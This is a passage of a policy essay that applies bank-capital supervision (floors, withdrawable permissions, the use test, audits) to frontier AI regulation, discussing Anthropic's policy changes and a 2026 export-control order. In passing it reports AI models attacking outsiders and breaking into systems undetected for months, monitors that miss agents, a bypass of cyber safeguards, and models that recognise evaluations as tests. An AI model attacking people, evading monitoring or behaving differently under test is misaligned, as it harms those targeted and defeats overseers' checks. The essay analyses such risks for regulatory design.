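In *The Importance of Internal Models for Credit Risk Sharing*, the Dutch pension investor PGGM adds that banks would stop looking for risks that the standard calculation leaves out, so many would miss the same danger and suffer together. PGGM covers banks' first losses on loans and relies on their estimates to choose which loans to cover, so it has an interest in keeping the models but also loses money when they are wrong. It admits that it has not yet seen banks shift toward riskier borrowers for this reason.

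The trade publication GlobalCapital objected to the floors when the Committee proposed them in 2016. Its *Basel isn't trying to fix bank models, it wants them gone* argued that the leverage ratio already checked models, that supervisors could reject bad ones, and that nobody would maintain a model for a negligible benefit. The point about supervisors is the weakest, because they had approved the German models that understated risk, and the ECB later found thousands of faults in approved models. The point about benefits is stronger, as the trading models show.

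Haldane's argument is convincing for setting a minimum, where resistance to manipulation matters most. The critics are right that a minimum is a poor guide to which of two loans is safer. A regulator can combine a floor with firms' own estimates if it sets the floor low enough that most firms stay above it, so that their estimates still affect their requirements.

### Minimum assumptions and duties for AI developers

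An input floor for AI would be a minimum assumption that a developer must use in its risk assessment, no matter how good it thinks its safeguards are. It would apply above a certain capability tier. For instance, a developer might have to assume that each safeguard fails at least one time in ten unless outside testers have shown that it fails less often.

Suppose a developer thinks there is a 10 percent chance that its model attempts an attack, a 1 percent chance that the monitor misses it and a 1 percent chance that a human reviewer then approves it. If the three are independent, the combined chance is 1 in 100,000. With the minimum assumption for both safeguards, it is 1 in 1,000. A similar rule for security could require the developer to assume that thieves will obtain the model, unless an outside team has recently tried to steal it and failed.

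The German example is a warning against setting these numbers at the lowest plausible value. A regulator should base them on past failures, although few are on record so far. In one, Anthropic's biological-weapons filters did not cover contractors' conversations. If Anthropic had been required to assume that some conversations went unfiltered, it might have given a higher risk rating in February 2026, before anyone found the gap.

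The equivalent of the leverage ratio is a duty that depends only on a model's size. California's deadline for reporting incidents already works this way. Such duties are hard to avoid, but a developer cannot reduce them by making its model safer. They should therefore be lighter than the duties of the higher tiers, just as a leverage ratio works best when it is not the main constraint.

An output floor would limit how many of a tier's duties a favourable self-assessment could remove. The comparison with banks is difficult here because many safety duties, unlike capital, are not divisible. A bank that needs 27.5 percent less capital still has a smaller cushion. If a developer secures only 72.5 percent of the servers that store a model, a thief can take the whole model from one of the others.

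Counting duties does not solve the problem either. If a tier had eight duties and a favourable assessment could remove two, a developer could drop outside testing and protection against theft, then keep six cheaper ones. The floor has to be a list that names the duties and specifies what the developer may change about each. For a model that could significantly help people with basic training to cause serious harm, the list might look like this:

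| Duty | What a favourable self-assessment could change |
|---|---|
| Report serious incidents | Nothing |
| Protect the model from theft | The method, if an outside team has tested it |
| Have outsiders test the safeguards before release | The amount, for example from 400 hours to no fewer than 290 |
| Use the minimum assumptions about safeguards | Nothing, unless outside tests support a better figure |
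| Filter every conversation | The method, or the whole duty if another safeguard works at least as well |

Only the testing hours resemble capital, so a percentage floor suits them. At 72.5 percent of 400 hours, the floor is 290. For the other duties, the regulator has to decide what is essential without a formula. It will make some mistakes, and it will need to revise the list regularly as safeguards improve.

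One advantage of a list of duties over a percentage is that outsiders can more easily see when someone weakens it. The American capital proposals run to more than 1,800 pages, and few people outside banking would notice if a floor became a cap. Many more would notice if a government deleted the duty to protect dangerous models from theft.

Disclosure could add a check on developers that meet every minimum. Pranav Mehta has proposed publishing a model's scores on standard tests alongside the developer's in-house scores. Barr defended the two American capital calculations on similar grounds, arguing that different methods assess risk differently and that comparing them is useful.

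The regulator should also let self-assessments reduce developers' duties enough to make applying worthwhile, or developers may abandon them, as banks did with internal models for trading risk. For example, the developer described earlier wanted to use identity checks and request records instead of filters for its 40 research laboratories. If filters were a fixed duty, it would have little reason to collect evidence that the alternative is as safe, and the regulator would never see that evidence.

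## Permissions that are granted in parts and can be withdrawn

A floor limits how much a bank can gain from using its own estimates. Supervisors also decide separately for each portfolio or trading desk whether the bank may use them, and they can withdraw that permission.

### From approval to withdrawal

A bank might have permission to model its mortgages and company loans while it uses the standardized approach for credit cards. Under the newest Basel trading rules, one desk can qualify for an internal model while another does not. The supervisor can therefore act against one bad model without affecting the others.

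Partial permission also tempts a bank to model only the portfolios where its own figures come out lower. Beyer and Kund cite one safeguard in *Severity over quantity. Drivers of supervisory capital add-ons in internal ratings-based models*, a 2026 working paper from the European Central Bank (ECB). A bank must model at least half of its lending to be eligible at all. As another safeguard, EU law requires a bank to get permission to give up a credit model and to show that it isn't doing so to lower its capital requirement.

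When a bank asks the ECB to approve a new model or a material change to an existing one, inspectors grade each fault in their report from F1 (low) to F4 (very high). After giving the bank a chance to comment, the ECB issues a binding decision based on the findings, with a deadline for fixing each fault.

If a serious fault suggests that the model understates risk, the ECB can also impose a capital add-on until the bank fixes the fault. For example, the ECB might order the bank to double its estimated default probabilities. For the earlier €100 million loan, raising the estimate from 0.5 to 1 percent would add about €1.8 million of capital.

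Beyer and Kund counted 267 inspections between 2014 and 2020 that ended in an add-on, which together required more than €10 billion of extra capital. The ECB's fines up to the end of 2020 totalled €44.3 million. Only F4 faults explained the size of an add-on; the total number of faults did not. Failures in handling data were especially likely to get a high grade. The link between grades and add-ons is partly to be expected, because inspectors who consider a fault serious will tend both to grade it highly and to impose a large add-on. The result is therefore better evidence of how supervisors decide than of which faults do the most damage.

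Better capitalized banks also received larger add-ons. Beyer and Kund suggest that some of these banks may have looked well capitalized only because their models understated risk. If so, a supervisor that inspected the safest-looking banks least would miss some of the worst models. An AI regulator that relaxed its checks on developers with low risk ratings could make the same mistake.

Trading desks can lose their permission automatically. A desk whose losses exceed its daily value-at-risk on more than 12 days in a year must return to the standardized approach. Credit models have no such trigger, so a supervisor has to decide to withdraw permission. The ECB has usually preferred capital add-ons and deadlines, even after finding severe faults. Banks have been slow to fix faults, and in the years Beyer and Kund studied, inspectors found new ones faster than banks fixed old ones.

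### JPMorgan's new model

In January 2012, a JPMorgan Chase unit that invested the bank's surplus deposits was over its value-at-risk limit. It had large positions in credit derivatives, and one of its traders later became known as the "London Whale." At the end of the month the bank switched the unit to a new model, which cut its value-at-risk from about $132 million to $66 million and brought it within the limit without the unit having sold anything.

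JPMorgan's internal inquiry, published a year later, found that the new model ran on spreadsheets into which staff copied data by hand. One formula divided the change in a rate by the sum of the old and new rates, although its designer had meant to divide by their average. If a rate rises from 100 to 110, the intended formula gives 10 ÷ 105, or 9.5 percent, while the faulty one gives 10 ÷ 210, or 4.8 percent. The inquiry concluded that this error had probably halved the measured volatility.

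The bank's own model reviewers had approved the change. The traders kept adding to their positions and eventually lost more than $6 billion. In May the bank went back to the old model, which put the unit's average value-at-risk for the first quarter at $129 million instead of the $67 million the bank had reported.

The model didn't cause the losses, and a supervisor might also have missed the spreadsheet error. But a supervisor with the power to approve the change could have asked why the new model showed half as much risk for the same positions. The EU's 2014 rules for credit models required approval for any change that lowered the risk-weighted assets under a rating system by 15 percent or more. Running both models side by side for a few months would also have kept the old model's higher risk figure visible.

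### Changes to Anthropic's thresholds

An AI developer can similarly get a more favourable result by rewriting the threshold a model has to cross. In its August 2026 report, Anthropic lists new thresholds for automated research and novel weapons among the changes since February, and it explains its reasons in the public log of changes to its safety framework (Anthropic, 2026).

Anthropic clarified the research threshold on April 2. "Doubling the rate of progress" could have meant that AI capabilities were advancing twice as fast or that researchers were twice as productive. Anthropic said it meant capabilities, and that the substance had not significantly changed. But researchers could become twice as productive well before capabilities advance twice as fast, so the threshold is probably easier to stay below under Anthropic's reading.

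Anthropic changed the weapons threshold on May 26 to "better track the threat model of concern." According to The Next Web, the threshold had covered AI that could "significantly help" the groups in question, and now covers only AI that could "functionally substitute" for scarce human experts. ConductAtlas' *RSP v3.3 CB-2 Threshold Clarification* records that Anthropic called the change a clarification. The August report concedes that the company's models may give such groups significant help, but concludes that the models do not meet the new threshold. Under the old wording, Anthropic might have had to report that a model had crossed the threshold.

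Anthropic adopted the new wording two weeks before releasing Mythos 5, and no authority had to approve it, though it may well describe the danger better. Earlier changes also came at convenient moments for the company. In 2024, after finishing a round of tests three days late, it extended the interval between tests from three months to six, explaining that this would avoid rushed work. In May 2025, it removed protection against sophisticated insiders from the requirements of its stricter security standard. Eight days later it released Claude Opus 4, the first model to which it applied that standard.

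Thezvi now expects any frontier developer to rewrite a threshold if a model crosses it in a way that seems harmless, but also to act cautiously if a model is obviously dangerous yet still below the threshold. Thezvi argues that developers should sometimes be able to loosen their rules, but should need a much better reason to do so while a decision about a model is pending.

A regulator could treat any loosening of a threshold as a material change that requires its approval. Until it approved the change, the developer would report its results under both the old and new wordings and follow the stricter one. Tightening a threshold would require only notice. The same rule could cover weaker safeguards and new internal uses.

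New models are harder to regulate this way because developers release them too often for a full review of every one. The regulator could exempt a model that scores close to its predecessor on the standard tests, but only for risks that depend mainly on capability. It would still need to review the risk of loss of control for each new model, since Mythos 5 attacked outsiders far more often in simulations than Opus 4.8 did.

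### Separate permissions for AI risks

An AI developer's permission to depart from its tier's default duties could apply separately to each risk, and to use inside and outside the company. The regulator would name the suspending events in advance:

| Risk | Evidence needed | Events that suspend permission | Default duties, internal use | Default duties, public use |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Biology | Trials with outside specialists; proof that safeguards cover all traffic | Unprotected traffic, or a bypass that gives useful help with a weapon | Approved users only; log every request | Filter every conversation |
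| Cyber | Outside attempts to defeat the safeguards; tests of the model without them | A bypass that works for many kinds of attack, or a serious real attack | Run hacking tests on isolated networks | Send hacking requests to a weaker model |
| Loss of control | Outside attacks on the whole monitoring system; searches of past transcripts | Unsanctioned action against real people or systems | Human approval before agents reach outside systems or sensitive files | The same approval for agents that customers run |
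| Automated research | An embedded evaluator's measurement of how much AI speeds up research | Tests that no longer detect gains, or a measured doubling of progress | Outside review before a model helps build its successor | None beyond the tier's general duties |

Under this scheme, the discovery that Anthropic's biological-weapons filters did not cover contractors' conversations would have suspended the biology permission for internal use. The permission for public use could have continued once Anthropic showed that the filters had worked there. Mythos 5's attacks on outsiders in July would have suspended the loss-of-control permission but not the biology permission. Anthropic would probably have no permission for automated research today, because its most concrete tests no longer detect gains and METR thinks Anthropic's models may already have crossed the threshold.

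A regulator could also apply an equivalent of the capital add-on to AI developers. Suppose a developer has evidence that its monitor misses 1 percent of attacks, but an inspector finds that the monitor does not cover a fifth of the company's agents. If attacks are equally likely from any agent, the true miss rate is 20 percent plus 1 percent of the remaining 80 percent, or 20.8 percent. The regulator could make the developer use that figure until the monitor covered all its agents, which would make its estimate of the harm getting through about 21 times as high. The developer could keep its permission if it still met the required standard with the higher figure.

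A permission can be withdrawn after an event only if someone notices the event. In a letter to Anthropic, the Office of Representative Casar pointed out that one of the break-ins by the company's models happened in April 2026 and went undetected for roughly three months. A permission could therefore expire after six months unless the developer had searched its transcripts and an outsider had tested the search. An expiry date is more useful for AI than for banks because the model in use may no longer be the one for which the permission was granted.

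### The June 2026 export-control action

A US government order has already led a developer to withdraw two frontier models, but the government had no system for granting permissions in parts and withdrawing them. On June 9, 2026, Anthropic released Fable 5 to the public and gave a small group of cybersecurity partners access to Mythos 5, the same underlying model with fewer safeguards. Three days later, the Commerce Department ordered Anthropic to cut off all foreign nationals, including its own foreign employees. Anthropic had no reliable way to check users' nationality in real time, so it switched off both models for everyone.

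The government acted after learning that Amazon researchers had found a way around Fable 5's cyber safeguards. *A Kill Switch for Frontier AI* (Rozenshtein, 2026, Lawfare) sets out both sides' accounts. David Sacks said the bypass enabled the "operability of a cyber weapon" and that Anthropic had refused to fix it or withdraw the model. Anthropic countered in its *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (2026) that the order gave no specific details, and that the method revealed a few minor, already known flaws that other public models could find. According to the think tank CEPA, the company also complained of a 90-minute ultimatum.

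Tech Policy Press reported that on June 26 the department allowed a list of trusted partners to use Mythos 5 again without a license. The department lifted the remaining controls on June 30, and both models were back the next day. Anthropic's *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026) describes the fix, a new filter that blocks the reported method more than 99 percent of the time but also stops harmless coding requests more often. The company also promised the government earlier access to new models and their safeguards.

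The action was fast and led to a repair, but its legal basis was weak. Rozenshtein thinks the department probably used a letter that immediately imposes a license requirement on a single company, without public comment. It had used such letters to block chip sales to China. This was the first use of export controls to restrict access to an AI model, and it is far from clear that using a model remotely counts as an export. In January the House of Representatives had passed a bill to extend the controls to remote access. There were also no published standards for when the government should withdraw or restore a model.

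Ten days before the order, President Trump signed an executive order that disclaimed any mandatory licensing of AI models. Adam Conner argues in the Center for American Progress' *The Trump Administration Has Created a De Facto Licensing System* that licensing now exists anyway. On June 26, OpenAI limited the release of GPT-5.6 to trusted partners at the government's request, and on July 8 Axios reported that the government had approved a broad launch. Conner infers that OpenAI had Anthropic's experience in mind. This is likely, though OpenAI described its decision as part of its ongoing work with the government.

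The administration finished a framework for such reviews in August but has not published it. Conner (2026) notes in *The Many Open Questions*, also published by Lawfare, that outsiders do not know which models the framework covers or who has seen it. The progressive Center for American Progress and the free-market R Street Institute both object to the lack of process. Conner would still give the government a temporary power to restrict models, with disclosure and court review.

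A bank under ECB inspection gets written findings, a chance to respond and a fallback that lets it keep lending. Anthropic received an order without specific findings and had no fallback for Fable 5. A narrower order was possible, because Anthropic already redirected requests that Fable 5's filters blocked to an older model, Opus 4.8. The government could have asked Anthropic to redirect all cybersecurity work while it fixed the bypass. Because the bypass had defeated the filter that recognized such work, Anthropic would have needed a much broader filter. That would have blocked many harmless requests, but most users could still have kept Fable 5.

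Published rules would also make favouritism easier to detect. Just Security found it unclear why the government had singled out Anthropic, which was already fighting the Pentagon in court over its designation as a "supply chain risk." Amodei's proposal for government power over releases had included protection against political favouritism. If a public list had set out which events suspend a permission, Anthropic could have checked whether the bypass was on it and whether the government treated competitors the same way.

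### When customers depend on a model

The threat of withdrawal deters a firm only if the firm believes the regulator will carry it out. The June order affected a model that, by Anthropic's count, served hundreds of millions of people. Rozenshtein wrote at the time that the government also wanted a quick settlement, because a long ban could shake confidence in the American industry. Axios' *The hidden risk of Trump's Anthropic crackdown* (2026) argued that the order gave customers a reason not to depend on American AI. Fable 5 had been public for only three days, so few businesses could have come to rely on it. A regulator would find it much harder to remove a model that hospitals and banks had used for a year.

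Bank supervisors also find it hard to withdraw permission, because doing so can leave a bank short of capital. Suppose a bank has $5.5 million of capital and risk-weighted assets of $100 million under the standardized approach, but only $55 million under its own models. Its capital ratio is 10 percent. If it lost permission for all its models, the ratio would fall to 5.5 percent, well below the 8 percent minimum, and the supervisor might have to rescue the bank from the effects of the supervisor's own decision. With the output floor, the bank would already be using risk-weighted assets of $72.5 million and would need $7.25 million of capital for the same 10 percent ratio. Losing its models would then reduce the ratio only to 7.25 percent, which makes the threat of withdrawal more credible.

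An AI developer should likewise stay ready to return to the default duties. Suppose a company has permission to replace its filters and has dismantled them. If the regulator suspends the permission, it must either let the model run without filters or cut off the company's customers. The permission could therefore require the developer to keep the filters working, practise switching them on, and keep an older model available. The regulator could also allow temporary exceptions for customers with critical uses, as the Commerce Department did for Mythos 5's trusted partners. The regulator would remove the whole model only if the default duties could not contain the danger.

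Internal use is harder to reverse because some of the code and data that Anthropic's staff produce with Model 2 may go into later models, and would remain there even if the company stopped using Model 2. A developer should therefore record what each internal model has contributed, so that a suspension can also cover contributions that others have not checked.

Once a developer publishes a model's weights, or parameters, withdrawal is practically impossible. Khawam (2026), in *How Export Controls Can—and Cannot—Reduce the Risks of Open-Weight Models*, argues that developers lose control at that point, though export controls can still work at the right chokepoints. A regulator could order hosting sites to delete the files, but it could not recall copies that people had already downloaded. Users can also remove the model's safeguards.

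Publishing the weights should therefore require separate permission, and a record of safe use through the developer's own service would not be enough to obtain it. Testers should assume that users will remove the safeguards and retrain the model for harmful tasks. If the model could then give significant help with a biological weapon, a promise to monitor it or issue a correction would not justify approving publication.

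## Making the risk assessment govern the release decision

A firm allowed to rely on its own risk assessment might still ignore it when making decisions. A bank, for example, could report one set of risk figures to its supervisor and run its business on another. Basel II tried to prevent this with the use test, which requires a bank to run its business on the same risk estimates that it reports.

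### The use test in banking

Under the test, a bank's ratings and loss estimates must play "an essential role" in how it approves loans, manages risk, allocates capital among its businesses and governs itself. The Basel Committee's *The IRB Use Test* (2006) gives two reasons for this requirement. A bank that used its estimates only to calculate required capital could gain by understating them and would have little reason to keep them accurate.

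If a bank also uses its reported estimates to set prices, making them too low costs it money. Suppose the true probability of default on the earlier €100 million loan is 1 percent, but the bank reports 0.5 percent. Its required capital falls by about €1.8 million. If equity costs the bank 10 percentage points a year more than borrowed money, it saves about €180,000 a year. But it also calculates its expected loss on the loan as €225,000 a year instead of the true €450,000. If it sets the interest rate using the lower figure, it undercharges by €225,000 a year, which is more than it saves. If it priced the loan with a separate, accurate estimate, it would keep the saving and avoid the loss.

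The bank has to prove that it passes the test. Examiners check whether it uses the reported estimates in its planning, in its everyday lending (approvals, limits, prices, staff bonuses) and in its reports to management. They also expect employees to challenge the estimates, since people who depend on a number tend to complain when it is wrong. Using worse data for the supervisor than for internal purposes is a warning sign. The current Basel rules, published by the BIS, also require a bank to have three years' experience with a broadly compliant rating system before it can qualify.

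Banks nevertheless keep separate estimates, often for good reasons. The capital formula uses the chance of default within one year, the loss in a downturn and the regulator's minimum values. To price a five-year loan, a bank needs the chance of default over five years and the loss in ordinary times. An early draft of Basel II had detailed rules on internal use, but the final text lets the estimates differ if the bank documents and justifies the differences. The ECB (2026) lets banks remove floors and safety margins from the estimates they use internally. In Britain, the PRA's *Use and experience tests* (2024) adds that the ranking of borrowers used for capital must play an essential role in the ranking used internally.

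This flexibility makes the test easier to evade. Some German banks seem to have charged interest rates that reflected more risk than they reported. A use test should have caught this, but the supervisors did not see the rates.

### Risk limits and prices

Using a risk estimate to make decisions does not always encourage accuracy. JPMorgan's investment unit had a reason to want a lower value-at-risk figure, because that figure determined whether the unit was within its limit. By contrast, a lender that underestimates risk when pricing its loans loses money.

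An AI release decision works more like JPMorgan's limit, since a low risk rating lets the developer release sooner. A regulator should therefore also look at decisions in which a low estimate can hurt the developer. Security decisions are the best candidate, because a developer that underestimates what thieves could do with its model may protect it too little and lose a valuable asset.

Hiring plans can serve the same purpose as the German interest rates. If a developer reports that its models are far from replacing its researchers but plans its hiring as though the models will replace them next year, one of the two estimates needs correcting. The regulator could also compare the developer's report with its computing budget and its forecasts for investors.

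### From evaluation to decision at three developers

Under Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 3.4* (2026), the company's experts assess the risks and draft a risk report. Other employees and usually some outsiders comment on it. The draft and comments go to the chief executive and the Responsible Scaling Officer, the employee in charge of carrying out the policy. These two decide whether the assessment is adequate and what it means for development and release, then inform the board and the Long-Term Benefit Trust. The report needs approval from the board and the trust only if a major part of the case for going ahead is "marginal risk", the argument that Anthropic's models add little to the danger that other companies' models already pose.

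No rating automatically stops a release. The report must explain whether the benefits justify the risks, so the two officers could approve a model they considered dangerous if they gave their reasons. Reports come out every three to six months, so a release can easily fall between two of them. If a new public model is significantly more capable than those already analysed, Anthropic must publish a separate analysis of it.

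Under the April 2025 version of OpenAI's framework, an internal Safety Advisory Group reviews the test results and safeguards and makes a recommendation. The chief executive or a delegate can reject it, and the board can reverse their decision. Under the September 2025 version of Google DeepMind's framework, a corporate governance body decides whether the written safety case is sufficient.

| Developer | What binds | What only advises | What leaders can set aside |
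|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | Regular risk reports; weapons safeguards at least as strong as today's | Comments from staff and outsiders | A high rating, if they argue that the benefits justify the risk |
| OpenAI | Safeguards for models rated High or Critical | The Safety Advisory Group's recommendation | The recommendation; some safeguards, if a competitor releases a similarly dangerous model without them |
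| Google DeepMind | An approved safety case | Early-warning tests | Parts of the framework, if other developers do not adopt similar protections |

These rules bind a company only until it changes or drops them. California requires large developers to follow their published frameworks, but a developer can still change its framework.

### The end of Anthropic's pause commitment

Anthropic's original 2023 policy came closer to basing the release decision on the risk assessment. The company committed to pausing development and deployment if a model was about to reach a new capability level and the required safeguards were not ready. Version 3.0 of the policy dropped this commitment on February 24, 2026.

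Two narrower promises replaced it. Anthropic will delay a model if it has a clear lead over competitors and cannot make a strong argument that catastrophic risk is contained. It will also delay if all its close competitors can make such an argument and its own protections are weaker than theirs. Both promises apply only to models past the threshold for automated research, which Anthropic revised again in July. Anthropic judges whether the conditions hold, and it can still pause in other cases.

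Anthropic explained that its thresholds had proved ambiguous. Its models passed most quick tests of biological knowledge, so it could no longer argue strongly that the risk was low, but passing did not show that the risk was high. Stronger models had appeared by the time laboratory trials finished. Government action had been slow, and a single company might be unable to provide the safeguards envisaged for later models. A RAND report had called its own highest security standard "currently not possible." Futurism reported that Anthropic's chief science officer, Jared Kaplan, told TIME that stopping training "wouldn't actually help anyone."

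The most important reason for a use test comes from *Responsible Scaling Policy v3*, by Karnofsky (2026), who led the rewrite of the policy. He reports that Anthropic's leaders thought there was a reasonable chance of crossing the next thresholds within two years. He saw no plausible way to have the safeguards ready by then without pausing, or nearly pausing, possibly for several years. This put "distortive pressure" on the company's risk assessment, because admitting that a model had crossed a threshold would have had such serious consequences. The German banks' estimates became less accurate for a similar reason.

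Two weeks before rewriting its policy, Anthropic had concluded that Claude Opus 4.6 did not cross its threshold for automating entry-level research, but conceded that ruling this out required more subjective judgment than it would like. Crossing the threshold would have obliged the company to make a detailed case that it had dealt with the risk of misalignment. The new policy removed both the threshold and the obligation, just as the commitment was about to become difficult to meet. This is consistent with Karnofsky's account of the pressure, but also with the less flattering explanation that Anthropic changed the policy to avoid the obligation.

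thezvi's *Anthropic Responsible Scaling Policy v3* says that many outsiders who follow Anthropic closely think it broke its word. In the LessWrong discussion of *Responsible Scaling Policy v3*, one critic recalled more than a dozen occasions when employees had described the policy as binding, and argued that a company has not committed to pausing if it can change the commitment at any time. Karnofsky replied that he had always expected a new kind of policy to change dramatically.

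Williams and Freund, in *Anthropic’s RSP v3.0*, point out that the old policy already let Anthropic lower its safeguards if a competitor was about to pass the same threshold without equivalent safeguards. They already doubted that Anthropic would ever pause, and on balance they prefer an honest policy to a promise the company would not keep. But they think it could have promised more without giving up much, such as by requiring the board's approval before it deploys models above a certain capability.

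That suggestion would have preserved some connection between the assessment and the decision. Karnofsky is probably right that the threat of a long pause distorted the assessment. Removing the consequence makes it easier to be candid, but a candid assessment may then change nothing. A demanding but achievable requirement would put less pressure on assessors than a pause of several years.

### Evidence that an assessment is in use

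A regulator applying a use test to a developer could ask for four kinds of record:

- **Dated assessments.** The people responsible should finish and sign the assessment before the decision. A publication date does not settle this. Anthropic published its sabotage report on Opus 4.6 after releasing the model, though it may have finished an internal version earlier.
- **Delays and changes.** The developer should write down at the time which finding made it postpone or alter a release.
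- **Overrides.** The ECB expects banks to analyse every year the cases in which staff replaced a model's rating with their own. A developer could likewise record each recommendation that its leaders rejected. A record with no overrides is ambiguous, because staff may have learned to recommend what the leaders want.
- **The same estimates elsewhere.** Security budgets and staffing plans should rest on the same view of what the models can do.

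The best-documented case is from May 2025, when Anthropic introduced stricter safeguards with Claude Opus 4 because it could no longer argue convincingly enough that the risk from biological weapons was low. Karnofsky believes that without the policy, the company's models would be easier to trick into helping with such weapons. Many teams had to cooperate to put filters into the company's products, keep them cheap to run and deal with customers whose harmless requests they blocked. More than nine months later, Anthropic still had no compelling evidence that the risk was high, so it had taken on this burden based on an uncertain assessment.

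Karnofsky is defending his own work, but he also criticizes the policy for concentrating security work on preventing the theft of models, perhaps at the expense of routine protections. Anthropic had other reasons to act, since a weapons scandal would have hurt its business. It had also relaxed one of the security requirements eight days before the release, so the assessment alone did not determine the safeguards.

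Other cases are harder to interpret. OpenAI slowed the release of Astra because of its cyber capabilities, which is what a working assessment should lead to. But the government had recently taken an interest in new models, and OpenAI may have expected an objection. OpenAI's limited release of GPT-5.6 is even weaker evidence that its assessments govern its release decisions, because the government had asked for the limits.

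Anthropic has withheld Model 2 from the public while its staff use it heavily. Risk could explain this, but so could a shortage of computing power or a wish to keep competitors from learning from the model's outputs. If risk is the reason, the company should be able to show why heavy internal use was acceptable. A record from before the decision would help a regulator tell which explanation is correct.

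### Decisions about internal use

*Internal Deployment Gaps in AI Regulation* (Kwon and Casper, 2026) explains why letting staff use a model can be riskier than selling customers access to it. Companies often use "helpful-only" versions internally, designed to comply with any request. An internal model may also be able to change the company's code, start training runs and direct other AI systems.

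Some rules cover internal use poorly. Kwon and Casper find that the EU's AI Act probably applies when a company puts a system into service for its own use, but the Act exempts systems built and used solely for scientific research. Nobody has tested where that exemption ends, and much of the internal use at AI companies is research. California's law covers internal use explicitly but leaves key terms such as "extensively" undefined. It requires quarterly summaries but doesn't specify which changes to a system require a new summary sooner. A federal bill introduced in 2025 would allow enforcement only after a company releases a system externally.

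Anthropic's policy also allows staff to use a model internally before the company publishes an analysis of its risks. The company has 30 days to publish an analysis after it determines that an internal model poses significantly greater risks than those it has already analysed. If staff begin using a model on March 1 and the company makes this determination on March 20, the analysis is due by April 19, after seven weeks of use. The next risk report must consider whether the decision to use the model still looks reasonable. That review may improve later decisions, but it comes too late to govern the decision to use this model.

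Google DeepMind has extended its safety-case reviews to large internal deployments of models that could greatly speed up AI research. A regulator could go further and treat the first wide internal use of any frontier model as a release that requires its own dated assessment. Because developers can keep modifying an internal model without giving it a new version number, the rule should also require a new release decision when the model gains important access, such as the ability to start training runs.

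### Internal audit

Someone has to check that the records are true. Outside reviewers can do some of this, but an internal audit department is there all year. It examines how the company controls its risks, and it reports to the board instead of to the managers it examines. Bank rules require internal audit to review a bank's rating systems at least once a year. The ECB expects the auditors to form their own opinion on whether the models play an essential role in the bank's decisions.

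*How frontier AI companies could implement an internal audit function* (Gomez, Buick and colleagues, 2025) describes audits of models, of the systems around them and of the company's governance. Governance audits are a good place to start, because auditing a model requires scarce specialists and the results go out of date quickly. Governance changes more slowly, and ordinary auditors can already examine release gates, the handling of objections and controls on overrides.

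For a given release, an auditor could compare the dates of the final tests, the signed assessment and the launch. The auditor could also check that the company released the version it had tested, and ask staff who objected whether the record states their objections fairly. To audit the surrounding systems, the auditor could match conversation records against filter records. At Anthropic, this might have revealed much sooner that the filters were not running on contractors' conversations.

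Anthropic already commissions a roughly yearly outside review of whether it followed its main procedures, and it lets employees report violations anonymously. But the Responsible Scaling Officer approves release decisions, interprets the policy and oversees its implementation, so an auditor should not report to that officer. Banks must similarly separate the staff who control their rating systems from those who make loans. A yearly audit would also be slow compared with the pace of releases, since a major model comes out about every 110 days by the figures Gomez and colleagues cite. The auditors should check each important release as it happens and leave slower-changing matters to the yearly audit.

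### Following an assessment that is wrong

A developer could pass all these checks and still release a dangerous model. Anthropic's leaders, for example, could have followed the mistaken February 2026 rating for biological weapons. A bank that sincerely overrates its borrowers has the same problem, since it will use the bad estimates in both its lending and its reports.

Suppose a developer releases a model only if it estimates the yearly chance of a catastrophe at below 1 in 1,000. If its estimates are always ten times too low, it will release models with a yearly risk of up to 1 in 100. Following the assessment perfectly would not reduce that risk, and neither would an auditor who checked only the procedure.

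The Basel rules deal with part of this problem by making banks add a "margin of conservatism" to their estimates, and the margin must be larger when the data and methods are worse. A developer could do the same by basing its decision on the highest risk it considers plausible. If its best estimate were 1 in 2,000 but it could not rule out 1 in 200, it would have to treat the risk as 1 in 200 and hold the model back until it had better safeguards or better evidence. But a developer that is too optimistic about the risk will probably also be too confident in its estimate, so the regulator should set the margin.

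## Capital charges and release gates

A release gate is a yes-or-no condition for deployment, under which a developer holds a model back until its estimated risk falls below a limit. A bank's capital requirement instead rises gradually with the estimated risk. It doesn't forbid the loan, and the capital covers the loss if the borrower defaults. A gate has to prevent the loss, because if the developer underestimates the risk and releases a model that causes a catastrophe, money could not make up for it afterwards.

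### A small error at a gate

If the bank reports a 0.9 percent probability of default on the earlier €100 million loan instead of the true 1 percent, its required capital falls from about €7.39 million to €7.11 million, which is still 96 percent of what it needs.

An AI regulator might allow a release only if the model scores below a limit on a test of dangerous capability. A model's score would vary slightly from one set of questions to another, and the standard error measures the typical size of that variation. If errors follow a bell curve and the model's true score is half a standard error above the limit, it has a 31 percent chance of scoring below the limit on a single test, which would let the developer release it as if it were safe.

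With three independent tests, the chance that at least one reads the model as below the limit is 1 − 0.69³, or 67 percent. A developer that may choose which result to submit can therefore double its chance of passing without falsifying anything. The table shows how often a model would pass under four rules:

| True score, in standard errors from the limit | One test | Best of three | Average of three | Must pass all three |
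|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 below | 84% | over 99% | 96% | 60% |
| 0.5 below | 69% | 97% | 81% | 33% |
| 0.5 above | 31% | 67% | 19% | 3% |
| 1 above | 16% | 40% | 4% | 0.4% |
| 2 above | 2% | 7% | under 0.1% | under 0.1% |

Averaging three tests is better than using a single test, both for models above the limit and for models below it. Requiring a pass on all three stops nearly every model that is too dangerous, but also blocks two-thirds of those just below the limit. Whichever rule the regulator prefers, it should choose the tests and the way of combining them in advance, and see the results of every test the developer ran. Averaging will not help if the tests share a flaw, for example if the model recognizes all three as tests.

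Banks can also choose among methods, as they did with their trading models. The lowest of three equally good estimates is on average about 0.85 standard errors below the truth, and using it reduces the bank's capital charge. Banks have this incentive to understate risk whether their loans are safe or risky, so supervisors have to look for understatement in both. In Germany, the largest errors were in the loans that banks reported as safest.

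At a release gate, a developer has the most incentive to seek a favourable test when its model is near the limit. A model far below the limit would pass anyway, and one far above it has little chance of passing under any test the developer could find. A regulator can therefore concentrate on the close cases, but in those cases the choice of test may decide whether the developer can release the model at all. According to the executive who led the rewrite of Anthropic's policy, the company's former commitment to pause put this kind of pressure on its risk assessments.

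More models will be close cases if the tests get less precise. Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues (2026) report in *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* that the capabilities that matter for AI research are also becoming harder to measure. If the standard error doubles, a model that was one standard error above the limit is only half a standard error above it, and its chance of passing a single test rises from 16 to 31 percent.

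### Anthropic's threshold for automated research

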